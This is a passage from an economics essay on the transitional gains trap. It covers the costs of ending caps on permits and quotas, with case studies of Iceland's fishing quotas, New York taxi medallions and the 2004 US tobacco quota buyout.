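It is also hard to set the right payment. Becker pointed out that cash might not give farmers the same amounts as the existing programmes do. Permits with a market price make this easier, but a farmer with unusually low costs may value his quota at more than the market price. Another reader of Offsetting Behaviour notes that paying everybody the average value could leave about half the farmers angry.

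Munger's main reply to Wittman and Becker is that nobody can make a believable promise to pay. If an official gives up the power to collect bribes in return for yearly compensation, the new government has no reason to keep paying once he has given it up. The official knows this and refuses the deal. Daron Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) likewise treats the lack of binding promises as a general reason societies fail to bargain their way to better policies.

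This is persuasive for corrupt officials, who can't go to court over lost bribes. Legal permit holders are in a stronger position. A government with good credit can pay them in full, or give them bonds, on the day the cap ends.

But paying early makes it harder for taxpayers to trust the holders. Farmers might take the money and then campaign for new support, and a government that sympathized with them once may do so again. A commenter at Offsetting Behaviour suspects that farmers could win new support this way but taxi drivers probably couldn't. The blog replies that any later support would probably cost less than the quota system does every year, and points out that New Zealand had kept a free market in farming for more than 20 years.

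Politicians may also prefer to leave the cap in place. Tullock treated the creation of transitional gains as a mistake, but Holcombe (2019), in *Transitional gains and rent extraction*, argues that it can serve politicians' interests. He draws on Fred McChesney's theory that politicians obtain money and support by threatening to take rents away. Once people own valuable permits, they will pay to protect them.

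Suppose the holders in the example spend $300 of their $800 each year on campaign contributions. Buyers will pay only for the remaining $500, so the permits become cheaper to buy out. But the politicians who would have to vote for the buyout would lose $300 a year in contributions, and no government could openly compensate them for that. McKenzie (2017), writing about tax deductions, points out, however, that beneficiaries have less reason to defend a policy when politicians take part of the rent. Holcombe's argument therefore works best where politicians collect enough to want the cap but leave holders enough to keep fighting for it.

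Finally, the expectation of a buyout raises its cost. If buyers became certain that the council would pay the full market price whenever it ended the cap, they would bid a cart permit up from $150,000 to $300,000. Tullock argued more broadly in 1986 that more efficient transfers would raise national income at first, but would also encourage people to put more effort into obtaining them.

Tullock's advice in 1975, quoted in AdamSmithWorks' *Avoid Traps with Adam Smith and Gordon Tullock* (2023), was simply to "try to avoid getting into this kind of trap". Adam Smith had been more hopeful two centuries earlier. He wanted governments to remove trade barriers slowly and after a long warning, because owners can't easily put workshops and warehouses to other uses. Tullock knew of a large exception to his pessimism. Nineteenth-century England had deliberately dismantled a highly developed system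 of privileges, and in 1986 he called for careful research into how reformers had built the political support to do it.

### Measuring the trap in Iceland's fisheries

If repeal is unfair because of the people who bought at full price, it should help to know how much of their money is still at risk. Byrne, Oostdijk and colleagues calculated this for Iceland in *The Transitional Gains Trap in Grandfathered Individual Transferable Quota Fisheries* (2024). Under the system introduced in 1991, vessel owners hold transferable quotas, each a share of the total catch that the government allows. Existing fishing businesses received the first quotas free. Taxes on the rent from quotas have repeatedly become an issue at Icelandic elections, and the trap would make it harder for a government to take quotas back and reallocate them.

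Byrne and colleagues add up what firms have invested in quota, subtract the windfall profits that offset it, and divide the result by the value of all quota. This gives a figure from 0 to 100 per cent, and a higher figure means a greater threat of a trap. Byrne's doctoral thesis, *Insights into the performance of Iceland's ITQ system* (2021), contains an earlier version of the work and explains the method. Byrne values firms' purchases and sales at average quota prices, estimates rent from reported profits or quota lease prices, and assumes a 6 per cent annual cost of capital.

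A simplified calculation shows why the measure can fall. Suppose a firm with a 6 per cent cost of capital pays $500,000 for a quota that earns $50,000 a year. After one year, the cost of capital raises its investment to $530,000 and the earnings reduce it to $480,000. If nothing changes, the firm recovers its investment in the sixteenth year. If it had bought at a price yielding only 6 per cent, it would never recover its investment.

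The measure was 29 per cent for Iceland as a whole in 2016. Byrne and colleagues conclude that the trap was not a major constraint on reallocation, though the results varied between species and depended on the assumptions. The thesis had reported values generally below 60 per cent for the commercially important species. It left out ownership changes through mergers, which it treated as firms pooling their interests. If some of those mergers were really purchases of quota, the true figure would be higher.

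A calculation based on reported profits could also err in the other direction, by making firms look further from recovering their money than they were. Many Icelandic fishing firms also own processing plants, so they can sell fish to themselves at a low price and record the profit in processing. Byrne estimates that the rent passing from fishing to processors, crews and the government exceeded the reported profits of fishing in every year from 2008 to 2014. Byrne speculates that vessel owners and fishermen's unions both benefited from hiding the rent, because this reduced public pressure to share it. That would fit Tullock's account of why transfers take complicated forms.

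The 29 per cent measures money that firms have yet to recover, so it is more useful for judging what a fair settlement might cost than for predicting how hard firms would resist. A firm that recovered its investment years ago would still have reason to resist losing a valuable quota. Iceland would still need to limit catches after taking the quotas back, so the rent would continue and the government could sell the rights again. In principle, it could refund the unrecovered 29 per cent and keep the rest for the public. A government that lifted a cap altogether would have no rights to sell and would have to find the compensation elsewhere.

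## Taxi medallions: when a cap is bypassed instead of repealed

Kay wrote in 2004 that New York could no longer deregulate its taxis, because lifting the cap on their number would wipe out the savings of drivers who had bought permits. The city never lifted the cap, but the permits still lost about nine-tenths of their value between 2014 and 2021, after passengers began ordering rides from cars that the cap didn't cover. Such a substitute bypasses the cap by taking away the demand that made the permits valuable, while the cap stays in force.

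### From $10 to $1 million

During the Depression, unlicensed drivers in New York undercut the taxi companies, and in 1934 many taxi drivers went on strike. The city responded in 1937 by requiring every taxi to carry a medallion, a metal plate fixed to the bonnet (Jacobs 2022, *Distressed Drivers*). It charged $10 for each medallion and let owners resell them. The limit on medallions was 13,595 at first, according to Bagchi's *A Tale of Two Cities*, but some licences went unused and the number fell to 11,787 by the early 1940s, where it stayed until the 1990s.

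About half of the medallions were "independent", and their owners eventually had to drive the cabs themselves. Companies could own the rest in fleets. From 1979 the city let fleet companies lease cabs to drivers by the day, so a fleet owner could collect the scarcity rent without driving. By the end of the century, fewer than 30 per cent of drivers owned a medallion.

A medallion cost $100,000 in 1985 and $200,000 in 1997, according to a 2019 investigation reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Brian M. Rosenthal of The New York Times*. The price was still about $200,000 in 2002. By 2014 it was more than $1 million, although city records show that drivers' incomes had barely changed.

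The city helped push the price up. Mayor Michael Bloomberg faced a $3.8 billion budget gap, and in 2004 the Taxi and Limousine Commission, which regulates the trade, began auctioning new medallions. Former staff told Rosenthal that officials chose a series of small, sealed-bid auctions with rising minimum prices because they expected this method to raise the most money. The commission advertised medallions as a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and overstated their average price by 13 per cent on its website. Under Bloomberg and his successor, Bill de Blasio, the city made more than $855 million from selling medallions and taxing private sales.

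Tullock's first holders got their permits free, but the city sold these medallions at auction, so it collected the rent in advance and the winning bidders paid full price. The sales also gave the city a reason to want high prices, much as Holcombe's argument about politicians and rents would predict. In 2010 a city analyst warned that drivers were taking out loans they could not afford, and his superiors ignored him.

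Lenders once required a large down payment and full repayment within five to ten years. By 2013 many buyers put down nothing. Some loans lasted 50 years, and others required only interest payments, with no end date. Federal regulators had exempted credit unions' medallion loans from a rule requiring 20 per cent down. One fleet owner said in a speech that he overpaid at auctions to raise the value of the medallions he already owned.

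Existing owners also borrowed against the rising price, often to buy a house or pay for college. An owner who paid $100,000 in 1985 and later borrowed $600,000 against the medallion would have collected his transitional gain without selling. He would also have owed as much as many recent buyers, and his lender would have had a large stake in keeping the cap.

A rough calculation suggests that the 2014 price was optimistic. Buyers at the peak typically earned about $60,000 a year before loan payments. Mohammed Hoque, a driver who bought a medallion for $1 million that year, had been making about $30,000 a year driving other people's cabs. If $30,000 is a fair wage for the driving, the other $30,000 was scarcity rent. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a permanent rent of $30,000 a year is worth $600,000. To justify $1 million, the rent would have had to grow by 2 per cent a year for ever, with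 no risk of ending. With no growth and a one-in-twenty chance of losing the rent each year, the medallion would have been worth $300,000.

Buyers could point to a long record of rising prices. Jon Gray, president of the investment firm Blackstone, has said that medallion prices rose by an average of roughly 10 per cent a year over 66 years, according to *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%* (AutoMarketplace, 2025).

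### Rides outside the cap

Uber, which lets passengers request cars through a phone app, came to New York in May 2011. City law lets only medallion taxis pick up passengers who hail them in the street. The commission did not count a request sent by phone as a street hail, so the medallion cap did not limit the number of app cars. It wrote this view into its rules in January 2015. Medallion owners thought the distinction was absurd. In Manhattan, an app car usually arrives within three minutes.

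Kay had already noticed a milder bypass in British towns that capped taxi numbers, where private hire cars met part of the demand. Those cars were little use to tourists or anyone else who had not planned ahead, so a taxi licence kept much of its value. Phone apps removed most of the need to plan ahead.

Medallion owners were more successful at delaying changes to the cap itself. In December 2011 the state approved a new class of taxi that could pick up street passengers outside central Manhattan. Owners sued, and the commission issued no licences until the state's highest court upheld the law in June 2013. Uber operated throughout this period. When de Blasio proposed a limit on app cars in 2015, Uber mobilised its customers against it, and he dropped the proposal.

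By then Uber was growing fast. Jacobs reports that it provided 2 million rides in New York from April to June 2014 and 8 million in the same months of 2015, while yellow taxi rides fell from 42 million to 38 million. Uber gained more rides than taxis lost, so some of its rides were new. Taxis provided nearly 500,000 rides a day at the start of 2012 and about 350,000 at the start of 2016.

The table shows medallion prices over time. The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from *Rising Medallions Could Be Good News for All NYC Transportation* by Matthew Daus, who chaired the commission when the auctions began. The last figure comes from city records cited in *NYC's taxi union teams with Uber, hedge fund to demand healthcare* (Nessen and Khalifeh, 2026). The sources use different samples of sales, so small changes mean little.

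| Date | Price of a medallion | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $200,000 | Rosenthal |
| 2014 | $980,000 (median, independent) | Bagchi |
| Late 2016 | $525,000 (median, independent) | Bagchi |
| 2018 | $160,000 | Jacobs |
| May 2021 | $79,000 | Daus |
| May 2022 | $137,000 | Daus |
| October 2025 | $115,000 | AutoMarketplace |
| October 2026 | About $100,000 | Nessen and Khalifeh |

### Lost scarcity or bad loans?

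Rosenthal blames much of the damage on lending. Between Uber's arrival and 2019, revenue per taxi fell by about 10 per cent, while medallions eventually lost 90 per cent of their value. Almost all of the hundreds of industry veterans he interviewed thought the market would have collapsed even without ride-hailing. Many of them were lenders, who had an obvious reason to blame Uber instead, so their view deserves some weight.

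But the gap between 10 and 90 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. Scarcity rent is what remains after costs, so it can fall much faster than revenue. Suppose a cab collects $150,000 a year in fares, and the car, fuel and drivers' pay take $120,000. A 10 per cent drop in fares cuts the rent from $30,000 to $15,000. If buyers also stop expecting the rent to grow 2 per cent a year and start expecting a 5 per cent chance each year of losing it, the medallion's price falls 85 per cent, from $1,000,000 to $150,000, even with no bad loans.

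Bagchi compared New York medallion prices up to 2016 with taxi revenue, interest rates, drivers' wages and Google searches for "Uber", used as a measure of the app's spread. The rise in searches between 2013 and 2016 was associated with a fall of about $275,000 in the price of an independent medallion and $400,000 in the price of a fleet medallion. The median independent medallion lost about $410,000 between 2014 and 2016, so Uber might account for two-thirds of that. The same method puts Uber's effect in Chicago at a fall of $320,000, slightly more than the actual drop from $357,000 to $60,000.

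These are correlations, and Bagchi doubts that anyone could cleanly isolate one cause. Lenders were leaving the medallion business in the same years that searches for Uber rose, and the study's only measure of how easily a buyer could borrow is the interest rate. A rise of about 0.8 percentage points in that rate was associated with a price roughly $200,000 lower.

The 2002 price gives another rough way to separate the effect of lost scarcity from other causes of the fall. A medallion then cost about $260,000 in 2014 dollars, before lending had loosened and before Uber existed. If the rent grew no faster than drivers' incomes, more than $700,000 of the 2014 price came from easier credit and the belief that prices would keep rising. Lost scarcity would account for only the rest of the fall, from about $260,000 to $160,000 in 2018. This probably understates Uber's part, because interest rates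 were lower in 2014 than in 2002, which justified a somewhat higher price, and because the new competition gave buyers good reason to stop expecting further gains.

Credit probably explains most of how high medallion prices rose before they fell, while ride-hailing better explains why they haven't recovered. Debt also made the fall far more harmful, because buyers at the peak typically paid lenders $4,500 of the $5,000 they earned each month, so even a modest loss of fares could ruin them. More than 950 owners had filed for bankruptcy by 2019. Eight professional drivers died by suicide in 2018, including three medallion owners with overwhelming loans.

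### Relief for borrowers

De Blasio at first declined to fund a bailout. In March 2021 he offered $65 million of federal money, up to $29,000 a driver. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, the drivers' union, rejected the offer as far too little. Its members camped outside City Hall, and some began a hunger strike that October. After two weeks the city reached an agreement with the union and Marblegate, an investment firm that had become the largest medallion lender.

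About 3,000 drivers owed an average of $550,000 when the city announced the final version of its debt relief plan (Matthews, *New York City announces debt relief plan for struggling taxi drivers*, 2022). Marblegate Asset Management would cut each loan to at most $200,000. The city would pay $30,000 of this as a grant and guarantee the remaining $170,000. Drivers would pay interest of no more than 7.3 per cent and up to $1,234 a month, over at most 25 years (New York City Office of the Mayor, *Mayor Adams, TLC, Marblegate Asset Management, NYTWA Announce Historic Taxi Medallion Debt*, 2022).

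Marblegate gave up less than the headline figures suggest. Medallions were selling for about $137,000 in May 2022, so a lender could not have recovered anything close to $550,000 by seizing one. Under the agreement, Marblegate received $30,000 in cash and a guaranteed claim to $170,000.

*'I Don't See No Future'* (Schisgall, 2024) reports that by May 2024 the programme had helped almost 1,800 drivers and cancelled nearly $400 million of debt. The city had spent nearly $62 million on grants and set aside roughly $46 million for defaults. But it could not force lenders to take part, and the union estimated that 250 to 400 drivers were left out when applications closed that April. One lender refused to wait 25 years for its money. Others had bought loans cheaply and may have expected to collect more from drivers who were still paying. Lorenzo Ponce, who had bought a medallion for $550,000 in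 2009, owed one of these lenders more than $400,000.

The city gave relief by reducing loans, so it did not help drivers who had bought medallions with savings, even though they could have lost as much as those who had borrowed.

Some borrowers have since defaulted on their reduced loans. The commission's chair testified that medallions from defaulted relief loans resold for around $130,000 on average (citymeetings.nyc, *Current medallion values and TLC's role in the market*, 2025). At that price, the city would usually have to cover a shortfall. The city added $3.9 million for the guarantee to its 2026 budget (Drepaul, *Report on the Fiscal 2027 Preliminary Plan*, 2026).

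Drivers' incomes remain low. *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty* (Khalifeh, 2026) reports the commission's finding that the average yellow cab driver takes home between $40,000 and $58,000 a year before tax, and that operating costs have risen by about 16 per cent since 2022. Marblegate now owns more than 2,000 medallions. In October 2026 it joined the union and Uber in asking the state to use revenue from a surcharge on taxi rides to pay for drivers' health care.

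### Why the courts refused to help

The US Constitution requires governments to pay for private property they take for public use. Taxi owners argued that cities had taken their property by allowing new competition from Uber or additional taxis. Federal appeals courts rejected such claims from owners in Chicago, Milwaukee, Minneapolis and Newark. A New York claim failed because the owners had not first sought compensation from the state.

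Judge Richard Posner reasoned in *Illinois Transportation Trade v. City of Chicago* (2016) that a medallion gives its owner the right to operate a taxi, and that the city had not taken that right away. Chicago had never promised to keep out other kinds of transport. A licence to run a coffee shop doesn't let the owner stop a tea shop from opening, and a patent doesn't protect an inventor from someone who invents a better product. If old businesses had a right to exclude new ones, Posner argued, becoming obsolete would entitle them to protection.

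Posner thought that owners would have had a better claim if Chicago had confiscated their medallions. But he also quoted an earlier ruling that legislatures must be able to withdraw benefits they have created, because otherwise "statutes would be ratchets" that nobody could reverse without buying off the beneficiaries. That resembles the trap Tullock described, and the court declined to make it a rule of constitutional law.

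The owners also complained that Uber did not have to follow the fare and licensing rules for taxis. Posner replied that cities could reasonably regulate the two differently, because someone who hails a taxi knows nothing about the driver, while an Uber customer has signed a contract and sees the driver's name and the expected terms beforehand.

Jacobs accepts that the courts applied existing law correctly but thinks the law is too narrow. If New York had forbidden anyone to sell a medallion for more than $150,000, owners might have had a viable claim, even though they would have lost about as much as they did from competition. Jacobs would like courts to insure people who make large investments against harmful changes in policy. But such insurance would probably have pushed medallion prices even higher, as the expectation of a buyout would.

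Drivers tried a different argument in a 2021 class action, alleging that the city had deliberately misled bidders at its medallion auctions (Goodman 2025, *How are yellow taxis doing in 2025?*). That claim concerns what the city said when it sold the medallions, so it doesn't depend on any right to be free from competition.

### Governments that lifted the limit

Unlike New York, Milwaukee removed its limit on taxi permits. Permit holders sued and lost there too. Posner held that the city had always been free to repeal the limit, so its repeal "invaded no right", as quoted in Reason's *Victory Over Taxi Monopolists in 7th Circuit Court of Appeals*.

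Dublin had planned to give new licences to existing holders, the solution that Kay admired. The Irish High Court struck down the plan in October 2000 because the minister had no power to limit taxi numbers, and within weeks the government opened the trade to any qualified applicant. Licences had been selling for around 90,000 Irish pounds. The government refused general compensation, but it let holders deduct the cost of a licence from their taxable income and later paid between €3,000 and €15,000 to those in severe hardship. In 2015 the High Court rejected a test case for damages.

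Quebec compensated permit holders much more generously. A law passed in October 2019 abolished taxi permits, and the province committed more than C$800 million to compensation, based mainly on what holders had paid for them. This protected recent buyers, who had the strongest claim under Tullock's argument, and gave less to people who had bought cheaply long ago. Holders still sued for the market value of their permits, and in 2024 a trial court ordered the province to pay about C$144 million more.

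Jacobs lists the Australian state of Victoria among the places where licence prices crashed. Victoria removed its limit on taxi licences in 2017. It paid holders A$100,000 for their first licence and A$50,000 for each of up to three more, and put a levy on every taxi and ride-hailing trip to help cover the cost. Some licences had once sold for about A$500,000. Taxi operators and licence holders in Victoria and three other states sued Uber, alleging that it had operated illegally before the law changed. Uber settled for about A$272 million in 2024.

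Uber was already operating in both Quebec and Victoria before they ended their limits. Permits had lost much of their value by then, so holders had less to defend and governments had less to compensate them for. A bypass can therefore make formal repeal easier, although people who bought at the peak may already have suffered most of the loss. Dublin had no comparable substitute, and its market opened only after a court ruling.

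New York now plans to compensate the holders of horse-carriage medallions. In the autumn of 2026 the City Council voted to close the trade by June 2028. *Mamdani's plan to wind down carriage horse industry takes shape* (Kriegstein, 2026) reports that the mayor's office has promised to arrange medallion buybacks, though the drivers' union fears that the city will abandon the plan if money runs short. A ban leaves the owners with nothing to operate, so it is closer to the confiscation Posner described than to new competition.

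### A limit on the substitute

In 2018 New York stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars, partly to help taxi drivers. The limit was still in force in early 2026. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026) counts 103,618 licensed for-hire vehicles, including limousines and other pre-booked cars as well as those working for apps. That was 14 per cent fewer than in August 2019, even though trips had grown by 4.6 per cent in the past year. Some drivers and companies wanted more licences, but the commission refused.

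The limit on licences could have created a second medallion, but the rules make a very high licence price unlikely. Anyone can still get a licence for a wheelchair-accessible vehicle, and the commission issued 1,206 of these in a year. If such a vehicle costs $20,000 more to buy and run than an ordinary car, nobody should pay much more than $20,000 for an ordinary licence. The commission also reviews the limit regularly and could relax it, so a buyer could not count on the rent lasting. The review gives no licence prices. Any scarcity rent may instead appear in what drivers pay to hire a licensed car, or in the earnings of those who already have one.

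The limit on app cars did not restore the value of medallions either, since tens of thousands of the cars were already working when it began. Taxis have since gained from working with their competitor Uber, which sent them over 800,000 ride requests in Manhattan in one recent month. Owners have been putting stored medallions back into service.

Medallion owners could fight a change to the cap because it needed a public decision, and they knew in advance what they stood to lose. Uber needed no such decision to start operating, and by the time the damage to medallion owners was obvious, it had millions of customers who would have lost something if the city had shut it down. Uber could bypass the cap only because it applied to taxis hailed in the street and not to other car rides. If the 1937 law had limited every car that carried passengers for money, Uber would have had to persuade the city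 to change it, and medallion owners would have been ready to oppose the change.

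## Compensating holders: the US tobacco quota buyout of 2004

A government that openly lifts a cap has to decide whether to pay the people who lose money when it goes. In October 2004 the US Congress ended its tobacco quotas and promised about $9.6 billion to the people who owned them or grew tobacco under them. By then, lawyers and economists had been arguing for decades about whether such payments are wise.

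### Whether a government should pay

The legal scholar Frank Michelman made an influential case for compensation in 1967. He argued that when a government imposes a heavy loss on a few people without compensating them, they feel exploited, and others who see it happen may work and invest less for fear of being next. He called the total harm the demoralization cost. He compared it with the settlement cost, the time and effort needed to decide who should receive what. In his view, a government should pay compensation when the demoralization cost is higher, but drop the reform if each of the two costs exceeds its net benefit.

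Suppose that ending the food-cart cap would bring the town a net benefit of $1 million, that refusing to compensate the owners would do $600,000 of harm to morale and investment, and that settling their claims would take $50,000 of officials' and lawyers' time. The town should end the cap and compensate the owners. If settling the claims took $700,000, it should end the cap without compensating them. The compensation isn't counted because it only moves money between people, although raising it through taxes would add some waste.

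Michelman suggested that a loss caused by a vote discourages people more than a flood or illness because floods strike at random and people can insure against them, while a majority that has singled out one group can choose to do so again. He offered this as an assumption that existing law seemed to rest on, without evidence that people behave this way. In his view, a claim to compensation is stronger when the loss is large, distinct and easy to measure, and weaker when the losers had enough influence to obtain something else in return. Tobacco quota owners had a strong claim on the first test, since county offices had records of every farm's quota, but a weak one on the second.

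A more practical reason to pay holders is that the reform may otherwise fail. Trebilcock, in *The political economy of policy transitions*, gives the example of Britain's abolition of slavery in its colonies in 1833. Parliament gave plantation owners £20 million, almost 40 per cent of the national budget. At first it freed only children under six, and it made the other enslaved people keep working as "apprentices" until 1838 or 1840. William Wilberforce and many other abolitionists accepted these terms because plantation owners were powerful in the House of Lords. The people who had been enslaved received nothing. It is hard to argue that the owners deserved the money, so there can be a political case for paying holders who have no moral claim to it.

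Louis Kaplow of Harvard Law School made the main case against compensation in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). He argued that the risk of a policy change is much like any other business risk, and that it is usually more efficient to let markets deal with it. His later *Transition Policy* (2003) uses floods to explain why. Suppose a warehouse on a flood plain costs $100,000 and will bring in $112,000, but there is a 20 per cent chance that a flood will destroy it before it earns anything. The average return is $89,600, so it is not worth building. If the government promises to refund the cost after a flood, the owner's average return rises to $109,600, so the owner builds it at the public's expense.

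Someone who buys a quota is in a similar position. The high yield on Kentucky quota in 2001 already rewarded buyers for the risk of repeal, so compensating them as well would pay them twice for that risk.

Quota differs from a warehouse in that a higher price doesn't create more of it, but only gives more money to the previous owner. The waste comes from lobbying and from the barns and machinery that people buy to go with their quotas. Kaplow shares Tullock's concern that generous terms encourage lobbying. He also warns that payments can buy off opposition to bad reforms as well as good ones, and that they may go only to losers with political influence. A government can't avoid these problems by announcing that it will never pay and then paying anyway, since people will learn to ignore the announcement.

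### How the tobacco programme worked

In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down the law behind the acreage limits of 1934. The programme that Congress ended in 2004 began under a replacement law of 1938. Mathis and Snell describe how it worked in *Tobacco in Transition*. The government set a minimum price, called the support price, for each grade of leaf. A tobacco company had to bid at least one cent a pound above the support price to buy a farmer's crop at auction. If no company did, the crop went into a government-backed pool and the farmer received the support price.

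The allotments kept the pool from filling up. Department of Agriculture employees measured the fields, and farmers had to destroy anything they planted beyond their limit. Farmers responded by getting more tobacco from each acre, so in 1971 the limit for burley changed from acres to pounds. After 1982 growers and tobacco buyers covered the pool's losses through a levy, and taxpayers paid little for the programme directly.

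A legal formula kept support prices high even when demand fell, so the department had to cut quotas instead. Foreign growers improved their quality and charged less, so American leaf lost customers and the department cut quotas further. Capehart (2005), in *Long-Lived Tobacco Program to End*, calls this a downward spiral.

The decline sped up after 1997. American cigarette exports fell by more than half between 1996 and 2002, partly because manufacturers moved production overseas. At home, manufacturers raised prices to fund the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, which committed them to pay the states $206 billion over 25 years to settle lawsuits over the cost of treating smokers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the combined basic quota for flue-cured and burley tobacco fell 54 per cent, from 1,678 million pounds in 1997 to 773 million in 2004. The government took over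 all the 1999 tobacco left in the pool, at a total cost of about $625 million, and buried the last of it in landfills.

The rent on each remaining pound of quota rose because growers needed enough tobacco to keep their barns and machinery in use, and emergency aid helped them outbid each other. The average rent rose from 33 cents a pound in the mid-1990s to 57 cents in 2003 for burley, and from 37 to 63 cents for flue-cured. But owners had far fewer pounds to lease. Multiplying these rents by the quotas for 1995 and 2003 gives a total of about $526 million a year in the mid-1990s and $496 million in 2003, a fall of roughly a fifth after inflation. Owners also had good reason to expect more quota cuts.

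High quota rents turned many growers against the programme. In the 1930s the people who received allotments had grown the tobacco themselves. By the early 2000s about 359,000 owners were landlords who grew no tobacco, and only 57,000 farms still produced it. Flue-cured growers leased about two-thirds of the quota they used, and rent could amount to 25 to 40 per cent of what they got for their crop. Mathis and Snell think the landlords, who outnumbered growers by about six to one, had enough political influence to keep the programme going until they received compensation.

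### A decade of failed bills

Congressman Charlie Rose suggested a buyout in 1994. Senator John McCain's tobacco bill later in the decade contained two competing buyout plans, but the bill failed after weeks of debate. A presidential commission revived the idea in 2001 and proposed to pay for it with a cigarette tax of about 17 cents a pack for five years. Philip Morris, the leading American cigarette manufacturer, began lobbying hard for a buyout in 2002. Members of Congress introduced several bills over the next two years, but none passed.

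The bills differed over what should replace the quotas. Some would have let anyone grow as much tobacco as they liked. Others would have given active growers licences that they could not lease or sell. These growers would have kept a scarcity rent that nobody could buy, so a later Congress would have had no full-price buyers to compensate. But they would also have received buyout payments, even though they had lost nothing. Some health groups preferred to keep some production limits because they feared that cheaper leaf would mean cheaper cigarettes.

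Cigarette regulation caused even more trouble. Health groups and Philip Morris wanted the deal to give the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco products, and supporters of the buyout hoped this would win votes from states that grew no tobacco. Rival manufacturers lobbied against it because they expected limits on marketing to protect Philip Morris's large market share. Many members of Congress also disliked giving the government more power over private companies.

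In 2004 members of Congress from tobacco states attached the buyout to a corporate tax bill, the American Jobs Creation Act, which Congress was keen to pass before an election. The House version offered $9.6 billion from the Treasury and did not give the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco. The Senate version cost about $12 billion, charged it to the tobacco companies and gave the agency that power. Negotiators kept the House's payments, charged them to the tobacco companies and left out the regulation. The agency gained the power through a separate law in 2009.

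### What Congress paid

Owners received $7 for each pound of basic quota they had in 2002. Active growers received $3 a pound on their effective quota, the amount they could market that year. A grower who had not produced tobacco in one of the years from 2002 to 2004 lost a third of this payment. Growers who owned quota received both payments. The government paid in ten equal yearly instalments from 2005 to 2014.

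| | Quota owners | Active growers |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per pound | $7 | $3 |
| Number of recipients | About 437,000 | About 57,000 |
| Total | $6.7 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Average per recipient | About $15,000 | About $51,000 |

The number of owners comes from Capehart. *Tobacco Quota Buyout* (Womach 2005) gives about 416,000, based on records from 1999. By either count, the average owner got only about $1,500 a year. Two-thirds of the money went to North Carolina and Kentucky, which helps explain why their members of Congress worked so hard for the buyout.

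Basing the payments on 2002 quotas favoured owners. The department cut flue-cured and burley quotas by another 15 per cent over the next two years, so $7 per pound of 2002 quota came to about $8.20 per pound of the quota owners still held in 2004.

Manufacturers and importers of tobacco products paid for the buyout through a levy based on their share of domestic sales. Cigarettes accounted for 96 per cent of the levy at first, or about 5 cents a pack. The levy also provided roughly $0.5 billion to cover losses on old stocks in the pool. Australia had recently financed its dairy reform with a similar levy on milk. The waste such a tax usually causes was less of a problem here, since many people would count lower cigarette sales as a benefit. Because the levy applied to every cigarette sold in the United States, wherever its tobacco was grown, it gave manufacturers no reason to avoid American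 tobacco.

The manufacturers got some of their money back. The buyout cancelled about $2.6 billion that they still owed growers and quota owners under an agreement linked to the 1998 settlement. They could also expect cheaper leaf. The Congressional Research Service calculated that saving 60 cents a pound on their American purchases would be worth $270 million a year. Over ten years, the two savings would total $5.3 billion, about half of the $10.14 billion that the law allowed the fund to spend. Because growers and owners lost the payments they were already owed, the law brought them only about $7 billion in new money.

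*Impacts of the Fair and Equitable Tobacco Reform Act of 2004* examines the Act's effect on tobacco companies' shareholders and concludes that a government can deregulate a struggling industry without using taxpayer funds. But smokers probably paid much of the levy through higher prices, so the public still contributed.

The buyout paid owners over ten years, so it was open to Munger's objection that a later government might stop the payments. *Some Implications of the Tobacco Buyout* (Reaves, 2005) reports that some owners worried about this. They had just seen manufacturers sue to recover payments made earlier in 2004 under the agreement that the buyout cancelled.

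Under the *Fair and Equitable Tobacco Reform Act of 2004*, each recipient got a contract that they could transfer to a bank. A person due $10,000 a year for ten years could get about $81,000 at once from a bank that discounted the payments at 4 per cent, or a little over $68,000 at 7.5 per cent. Many people did this, so a Congress that stopped paying would have had to default on banks as well as farmers. *The End of the Tobacco Transition Payment Program* (Brown 2013) reports that by 2012 the government had paid $4.11 billion directly to former quota owners and $1.74 billion to growers. The government scheduled the last instalment for January 2014.

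### Whether holders were overpaid

The economist David Orden discounts the ten instalments at 5 per cent and values the $7 a pound at $5.68. Kentucky burley quota had sold for $1.75 a pound in 1999, $2.08 in 2000 and $2.58 in 2001, so Congress paid more than twice the market price. The payment was worth 21 years of average rent for burley quota and 16 years for flue-cured. Buyers of quota in Kentucky had been paying about four times the yearly rent.

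The payment looks more modest if the quotas would otherwise have lasted for ever, since a permanent rent of 40 cents a year is worth $8 at 5 per cent interest, which is what most of the earlier bills offered per pound. But buyers clearly didn't expect the rent to be permanent, because the 2001 price implied a yearly risk of repeal of about 19 per cent. A price of $5.68 would have implied only 6 per cent. Congress therefore compensated owners for income that buyers thought would probably be lost anyway, which Kaplow warns against.

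At the 2001 Kentucky price, all 959 million pounds of quota would have been worth about $2.5 billion. The payments to owners were worth about $5.4 billion. The comparison is rough because flue-cured quota may have sold for a different price. Hopes of a buyout might also have raised the 2001 price, which would mean that quota was worth even less without one. There is little sign of that in Kentucky, where the price rose roughly in line with rents.

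People who had bought quota earlier gained less. Reaves describes a farmer who paid $100,000 in 1997 for 50,000 pounds of quota. By 2004 cuts had reduced this to 25,000 pounds, for which the farmer was due $175,000 in instalments. At a 5 per cent discount rate, the instalments were worth about $142,000, almost exactly what the original $100,000 would have grown to in seven years at the same rate. The farmer had also collected seven years of rent, and so came out ahead despite paying full price and losing half of the quota to cuts.

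Many owners had never paid for their quotas, because allotments were passed down with family land. Pasour (2005), in *The Tobacco-Quota Buyout*, sees no economic, legal or ethical reason to compensate people who had benefited from a government-enforced cartel. That objection is reasonable for an owner whose grandparents received an allotment free, but much weaker for one who bought an allotment in 1997. Congress could have based payments on what each owner had spent, as Quebec mostly did with taxi permits. Owners had to work out that figure anyway, because they owed capital gains tax on the difference between it and the $7.

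The $3 for growers is even harder to defend as compensation, and makes more sense as a payment for their support. A grower who leased all of his quota would get a lower price for his tobacco but would no longer pay rent, and the Congressional Research Service expected these changes largely to cancel out. Some growers did lose, especially those with small farms or high costs, but the large, efficient growers who wanted the quotas gone got the same $3.

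Overpaying in one buyout may encourage other quota owners to hold out for similar terms. In *Reforming Canada's Dairy Sector*, Van Kooten (2019) reviews the tobacco case and several others in search of a way for Canada to end its dairy quotas without overcompensating farmers.

### After the quotas

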